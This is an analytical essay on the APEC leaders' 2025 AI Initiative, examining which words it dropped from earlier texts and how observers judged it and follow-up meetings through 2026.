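MarineLink's *Asia-Pacific Leaders Call for Shared Trade Benefits* correctly reported that the summit's declarations did not mention AI regulations, but the word is missing from all four texts, including the one from Seoul. The leaders also dropped "safety" and "risk", which is more telling because they reused so much of what their ministers had written three months earlier.

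According to APEC, the ministers in Incheon had called "safety, security, accessibility, trustworthiness and reliability" key to the benefits of digital technology. Both of the leaders' texts list the last four in the same order but omit "safety", which seems unlikely to have been accidental. The ministers had also wanted a human-centred approach to work and education "in light of both the benefits and the challenges" of new technology. The leaders kept the approach but left out that reason. The Initiative also has no equivalent of the ministers' call for strong risk management.

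The leaders kept some related language. They want AI to be secure and trustworthy, and they refer once to "challenges in the rapidly evolving digital landscape". Read generously, this covers much of ordinary product safety. But the Seoul Declaration went much further. It recognised the "particular responsibility" of organisations that develop and deploy frontier AI, the most advanced models. It also supported institutes for AI safety research and called for risk-based governance frameworks. It named the bodies its signatories meant to work with, including the UN, the G7 and the OECD, whereas the APEC leaders refer only to "appropriate specialized international organizations".

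Six APEC members had signed the Seoul text: Australia, Canada, Japan, Korea, Singapore and the United States. China and Russia had not. A document for all 21 members was always likely to be less substantial, regardless of the US position on AI in 2025.

### Summaries that add the missing words

Several news reports attributed wording to the Initiative that it does not contain. MLex's *APEC leaders approve South Korea-proposed AI Initiative* (2025) described its aims as "inclusive growth and equitable participation", but described the clause on the AI Center accurately. The Daily Tribune (2025), a Philippine newspaper, called the Initiative a major step towards "a coordinated regional approach" to AI governance. The leaders do write that AI transformation needs "coordinated approaches", but they are referring to adopting AI, not governing it. Korea Economic Daily reported that the Initiative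 sets out how to build a "safe and trustworthy" AI ecosystem. That wording may be a result of translation, because the Korean word for "safe" can also mean "secure".

"Inclusive growth" fairly describes what the leaders say they want, since both texts repeatedly use the phrase "for all". The region's governments agreed to help each other use AI, so "governance" and "safe" are more misleading, because they suggest an agreement on how to control it.

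### Why the text is so light

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a UN debate in late September that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" by international bodies (Axios, 2025). In the Security Council debate that Lee chaired the same week, members disagreed over whether to centralise AI governance or leave it to each country, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. CSIS, a Washington think tank, judged in *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* that the United States was alone in pushing back at the UN and was sceptical even of voluntary agreements.

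The policy did not change after Gyeongju. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." But he argued that governance "must be local" and that regulation should deal with particular sectors and uses.

At the Incheon event in August, China's vice minister of industry and information technology called for inclusive development and global governance of AI (Yoo, 2025, *China calls for multilateral AI cooperation, contrasting US export pitch at APEC*). The leaders' text nevertheless omits the word "governance". The two largest members, the United States and China, openly disagreed about the word by then, so leaving it out was an obvious way to get both to sign. American resistance is the most likely reason for the omission, although the published accounts record no objection to the word itself.

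The absence of "inclusive" from the leaders' texts is harder to explain, because the word had support. Korea had used it for its own proposal in March. On 3 August an APEC (2025) press release still described the forum's aim for AI as "safe, inclusive and sustainable". Later that month some members stressed the need for an inclusive approach to digital change, according to *Tangible Progress toward Successful APEC 2025* (2025), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

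The word "inclusive" also disappeared from the leaders' language on trade. MLex's *APEC leaders adopt joint statement amid conflicts over US tariff policy* (2025) reported that they dropped APEC's usual formula for a free, open and inclusive trade environment amid conflicts over American tariffs. The Trump administration's domestic campaign against diversity and inclusion programmes may also have made the word unwelcome, but that is a guess.

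The American position explains the missing "safety" least well. The United States had accepted the word in Incheon. In Chengdu the following July, ministers again wrote of a "safe, secure" digital environment and named "deliberate misuse of AI" as a risk. Neither statement could have passed if Washington had refused to sign anything containing the word. Perhaps a delegation examined the leaders' text more closely because its president would adopt it. Korea may have removed the word itself to avoid a fight, since safety had never been one of its three strands and the trade dispute was already threatening the summit.

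The leaders also wrote the disagreement over rules into the text, "acknowledging member economies' different approaches to their respective AI policies". This clause suits the United States, which doesn't want an international body telling it how to treat its companies. It also covers Korea, which has its AI Basic Act, and China, which has its own AI rules. The ministers repeated the clause almost unchanged at the meeting China chaired in Chengdu.

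## How observers judged the outcome, and what followed in 2026

Most early assessments praised Korea for getting the United States and China to accept the same text on AI. Observers' doubts were about how little the text required and whether the United States would stay involved. Over the next year, APEC members met on AI again in Chengdu and Shenzhen, China set up its own international AI organisation, and Korea began a larger project than the centre it had announced in Gyeongju.

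### Korea as convener

Draudt-Véjares (2025) made one of the fullest arguments for Korea's approach in *South Korea's APEC Moment*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary published the day before the leaders met. It argued that hosting gives a medium-sized country a year to shape discussions, call specialised ministerial meetings and offer its own policies as models for the region. Korea's AI law was one such model. Most APEC economies lack the resources to write their own AI rules, and Washington and Beijing are competing to set global standards. Korea could offer a "third path" because it is a technologically advanced democracy that is not trying to dominate the industry. Draudt-Véjares thought people should judge the summit by whether Korea could get very different economies to agree on practical frameworks, not by any breakthrough between the great powers.

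By that standard the AI talks succeeded, since all 21 members adopted a framework. But Korea did not get its AI Basic Act into the framework, because the leaders left each member to set its own AI policy. Smaller economies could still send officials to study the law, though that would depend heavily on the training centre Korea had promised.

In *How South Korea advanced its trade and technology agenda*, written for the Atlantic Council a few days after the summit, Orta (2025) called Korea a successful "global convener". Orta cited Korea's part in three 2024 meetings: the Summit for Democracy in March, the AI summit in Seoul in May and a summit on military AI in September. According to Orta, Korea had stressed weighing AI's risks against its rewards at these meetings. Despite this experience, Korea settled in Gyeongju for a text that covers the rewards far more fully than the risks.

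The Korean press was even more favorable. The Korea Times' *Gyeongju Declaration cements Korea’s leadership amid US-China rivalry* described the summit as "the passing of a major test" for Lee, who had brokered a consensus while settling a tariff dispute with Washington. It credited the Initiative with promoting "safe, human-centered systems", although the leaders had left out the word "safe".

The main opposition party also welcomed the declaration. Its chief spokesman, Park Sung-hoon, hoped that it would "not remain a mere formality" and would lead to cooperation that gave companies and markets more freedom. He was asking for results and less government intervention, not for stronger language on safety.

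### Regulation and the missing president

Orta came closer to a safety objection, noting that neither the APEC Initiative nor the technology deal Korea signed with the United States that week deals directly with AI regulation, unlike the European Union's AI Act or the G7's declarations on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. The EU comparison is a little unfair because the EU can pass binding laws and APEC cannot. The G7 comparison is more useful because the G7's AI declarations are voluntary, which shows that a forum can address safety without legal powers. But its members do need to agree on the subject, and the G7, unlike APEC, does not include China or Russia.

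Tom Ramage of the Korea Economic Institute of America (KEI) was more worried about absences from the summit. KEI's *South Korea's Policy Progress from APEC 2025* judged that Korea had not seen such consequential diplomacy in years. KEI is a registered agent of a public research body that the Korean government set up, which is a reason to discount some of the paper's praise. But Ramage also warned of a "vacuum". President Trump had left before the leaders' meeting, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent taking his place, and had already left that year's G7 early. Ramage expected China to use such absences to promote its own projects, and thought the 2026 summit in Shenzhen might show "just how China-focused the APEC forum could become".

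Trump's absence seems to have done little harm to the United States' position in the negotiations. American officials still took part, and the leaders' texts left out both the World Trade Organization and AI governance. But Xi Jinping drew the attention that Washington lost. A year later, Trump went to Shenzhen and posed with Xi and Lee for the leaders' photograph.

### Can a voluntary text do much?

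Park's fear of a "mere formality" is an old objection to APEC, and it applies strongly to an AI plan without targets, a fund or penalties. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025), a study from the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge, makes the opposite case. The researchers analysed 327 official documents on AI from 2015 to 2024: 72 from APEC, 85 from the Southeast Asian group ASEAN, 99 from the African Union and 71 from the G20. They used a language model for the first round of sorting by theme, then checked the quotations by hand and mapped how the themes connected.

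Turobov and colleagues found that the four forums had much the same priorities but pursued them by different means. They call this "functional equivalence", meaning that different institutions can do the same job. To reduce bias in AI systems, for example, APEC favours "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies try out new products under supervision, while the African Union promises datasets that better represent Africans. Turobov and colleagues also argue that training itself serves as enforcement in these forums, because governments comply when their peers help them to, without any threat of punishment.

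Some participants at an APEC forum in Chengdu in July 2026 argued that APEC's gradual, voluntary method suits a technology that is still changing quickly, according to 央视新闻's *聚焦创新、治理、普惠 《关于促进亚太地区人工智能发展的声明》发布* (2026), a report from China's state broadcaster. Eduardo Pedrosa, the head of APEC's secretariat, said the forum wanted to help its members' different systems work together, not force one system on them.

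This is a good argument about skills. A health ministry that wants to use AI in rural clinics is more likely to lack trained staff than to lack a legal duty to train them. The argument is much weaker when companies in one economy create risks for people in another. A course in Seoul might help a Peruvian official judge an AI product before buying it, but it would give Peru no say in how an American or Chinese developer tests its most powerful models.

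The evidence is also limited because official documents can show that forums share priorities, but not that their programmes changed anything. The study covers only the period before the Trump administration began rejecting international AI governance. Peer support also requires someone to pay for the teachers and send the students, so much depends on what members did after Gyeongju.

### The claim to be first

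In an article that drew heavily on the presidential office's account, Asia Business Daily called the Initiative the first leaders' agreement on AI to include both the United States and China. Orta more broadly called it "the first documented agreement endorsed by both".

The broader claim is wrong because both countries had already backed the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union agreed at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. That declaration was entirely about AI and included a warning that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Both countries had also accepted the August 2025 statement by APEC's digital ministers, which Orta mentions in the same article.

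Neither of those was a leaders' text for the two countries, since both had sent lower-ranking officials. But both belong to the G20, whose leaders' declarations had covered AI several times. In Osaka in 2019, with Trump and Xi present, the leaders welcomed non-binding AI principles. In New Delhi in 2023, G20 leaders promised an approach to governing AI that would encourage innovation while taking account of the risks.

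The claim is therefore true only in a narrow sense. The APEC Initiative appears to be the first separate document wholly about AI that both countries adopted at a leaders' summit, though Bessent was standing in for Trump. It is weaker on risk than the Bletchley and New Delhi texts. The timing is more impressive than the format, because Korea won American consent to a multilateral AI document about five weeks after the White House rejected global governance of AI at the United Nations.

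### Xi's AI organisation

Xi also promoted an AI proposal in Gyeongju. On 1 November he called for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Beijing had announced earlier in 2025. According to Reuters' *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at APEC* (2025), he said it could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community". Chinese officials suggested Shanghai as its base. In his speech, published as *Jointly Forging a Sustainable and Brighter Future* (Xi, 2025), he contrasted the promise of AI with weak growth and "a widening gap in global development". Lee made a similar argument about unequal access but did not ask APEC for a body that could write rules.

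APF Canada's *APEC Declaration Hints at a Changing Indo-Pacific* observed that members "didn't appear to bite" on Xi's idea for a new organisation but were receptive to the Korean initiative. American opposition alone would have stopped APEC from endorsing the organisation, but China did not need APEC's permission to create it.

*Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reports that, ahead of an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026, 29 other countries, including Pakistan, Russia and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement with China to establish the organisation. It is unclear whether Korea signed. Joining would have carried some diplomatic risk, because Korea buys most of its advanced AI processors from an American company. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group in Washington, described the organisation as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI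 supply chains among partner countries.

Lee's plan has American support but requires very little of anyone, while Xi has a permanent organisation that the United States did not help propose and is unlikely to follow. Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, only about 1,000 a year but a commitment that others can check.

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI development and governance, Ng and Chan reported. If that dialogue works, the two countries will have less need for Korea as a go-between, but smaller economies will not take part.

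### The Center and the Hub

Korea's own training institution, the Asia-Pacific AI Center, has been slower to take shape. On 22 December 2025, the southeastern steel city of Pohang launched a bid to host it, according to Asia Business Daily. The city promised to help close the region's technology gap, show how factories, energy systems and cities can use AI, train people, and develop norms for "safe and responsible" AI. Developing norms goes beyond the purpose APEC leaders acknowledged for the Center.

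Pohang's best argument was its experience hosting the Asia Pacific Center for Theoretical Physics, in which 19 countries take part, for about thirty years. Google Cloud also spoke at the launch, presenting its vision of the AI center and of Pohang's future. As an American cloud company, it has an obvious interest in a center that will teach governments around the region how to use AI. But the launch was a city event, not a government decision, and the article gave no budget for the AI center.

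Eleven months later, on 19 November 2026, Lee told APEC leaders that the Center was "now being established" and would be a hub for regional cooperation, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Lee outlines Korea's role in APEC cooperation on AI, energy, inclusive growth* (2026). His reported remarks about the Center included no site, budget, opening date or number of trainees. The Initiative that the Center is meant to support lasts only five years, and the first was nearly over, although a year is not unusually long for setting up an international institution.

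The government moved faster on a separate and more ambitious project, the Global AI Hub, which would bring the AI work of United Nations agencies and other international bodies to Korea. Asia Business Daily (2026) traced the project to the weeks after Gyeongju, when Lee's AI policy secretary, Kim Woochang, suggested that Korea should aim for more than APEC's AI work. The prime minister led a task force to win the right to host the hub. Kim and a member of parliament, Cha Ji-ho, had been drafting plans for an alliance of UN agencies on Lee's instructions since late 2024, so the idea predated the summit, which gave them an opportunity to pursue it.

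Under their plan, UN bodies would first build a shared AI platform with its own specialist staff, and each agency would then apply it to its own projects. Korean officials said that seven countries had competed, including the United States, China and Japan, and that others had offered far more money. They said Korea won because it had a detailed plan when UN agencies were short of both AI experts and American funding.

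Six UN-affiliated organisations signed letters of intent in March 2026. On 21 May Korea issued a joint statement with nine international organisations and five multilateral development banks. This is firmer outside support than the Center has received from APEC. Still, a letter of intent usually leaves both sides free to withdraw, and the account of a hard-fought victory comes mostly from people who worked on the bid. In late May, Korea had not yet chosen a host city or agreed with the UN on staff numbers and the share of Korean employees. Officials hoped to open the Hub in 2027 but were still discussing how to include it in that year's budget.

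An official in Cha's office said the UN side saw Korea as a place to share data without depending on the United States or China. Korea may offer that independence in where the data is stored and whose law applies to it, but this is harder to claim for computing power, given how many processors Korea has ordered from Nvidia, a US company.

### Chengdu

APEC members took up AI again when their digital ministers met in Chengdu on 23 July 2026, with China as host. In a statement published by APEC, the ministers said the Initiative would continue to guide them. They acknowledged "positive progress" on the digital economy but did not describe what any member had done under the Initiative or mention Korea's Center.

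The ministers added points that the leaders had left out in Gyeongju. They expressed "deep concern" about online scams and encouraged industry to "enhance accountability". They also supported open-source models with strong security. China and the United States both had reason to agree, because Chinese companies release many of the most popular open models and Washington had promised in 2025 to back open models.

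A separate forum of ministers, officials, companies and researchers issued a statement on AI the next day. APEC (2026) listed its four priorities as secure development, responsible adoption, conditions for innovation, and broad participation. The full text, in 光明网's *APEC人工智能高级别论坛关于促进亚太地区人工智能发展的声明* (2026), praises market-oriented policies, which sounds close to the American position. In the Chinese version, members also encourage AI development that puts *anquan* first, a word that can mean either safety or security. APEC's English summary uses "secure", so this may be less of a return to safety than it seems.

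The forum's most practical result was the members' agreement to hold an AI policy dialogue during full meetings of the Digital Economy Steering Group, which will give officials somewhere to discuss AI besides the short yearly review of the Initiative. Pedrosa told the forum that the Initiative gave members "a practical framework" for sharing expertise, APEC reported.

### Shenzhen

Lee told business leaders in Shenzhen on 18 November 2026 that the Initiative was a shared promise and that the priority now was to put it into practice. He warned that AI could deepen economic division if only the leading countries and companies cooperated on it, according to iNews24. He said companies in developing countries should be able to use AI to raise their productivity, and small firms should be able to turn small ideas into new products. He also said Korea would share its industrial experience and expand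 exchanges of companies and skilled people.

His warning was more pointed than his remarks in Gyeongju on inequality, but it was still about who benefits from AI. Xinhua's *Asia-Pacific economies must not halt commitment to openness, S. Korean president says* (2026) summed up this part of the speech as a call for "inclusive innovation", so Lee was still using a word the leaders had kept out of the Initiative.

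At the leaders' meeting the next day, Lee presented the AI basic society as the standard for a new era, according to Lee Dasom's (2026) article on the Korean government's website, *President pitches AI, energy security, inclusive growth to APEC*. He offered to share what Korea had learned from developing advanced models with private companies, building computing infrastructure and using AI in manufacturing. Those lessons would suit an economy with factories and a reliable power supply, such as Malaysia, better than one where villages still lack internet access.

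The leaders then adopted a general declaration, which Xinhua published that evening as *2026 APEC Leaders' Shenzhen Outlook* (2026). They also adopted a separate statement, which Xinhua published the following day as *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (2026). This statement covers digital and emerging technologies and mentions employment in its title, whereas Korea had chosen to focus its technology document on AI alone. The digital ministers plan to meet again in Viet Nam in 2027.
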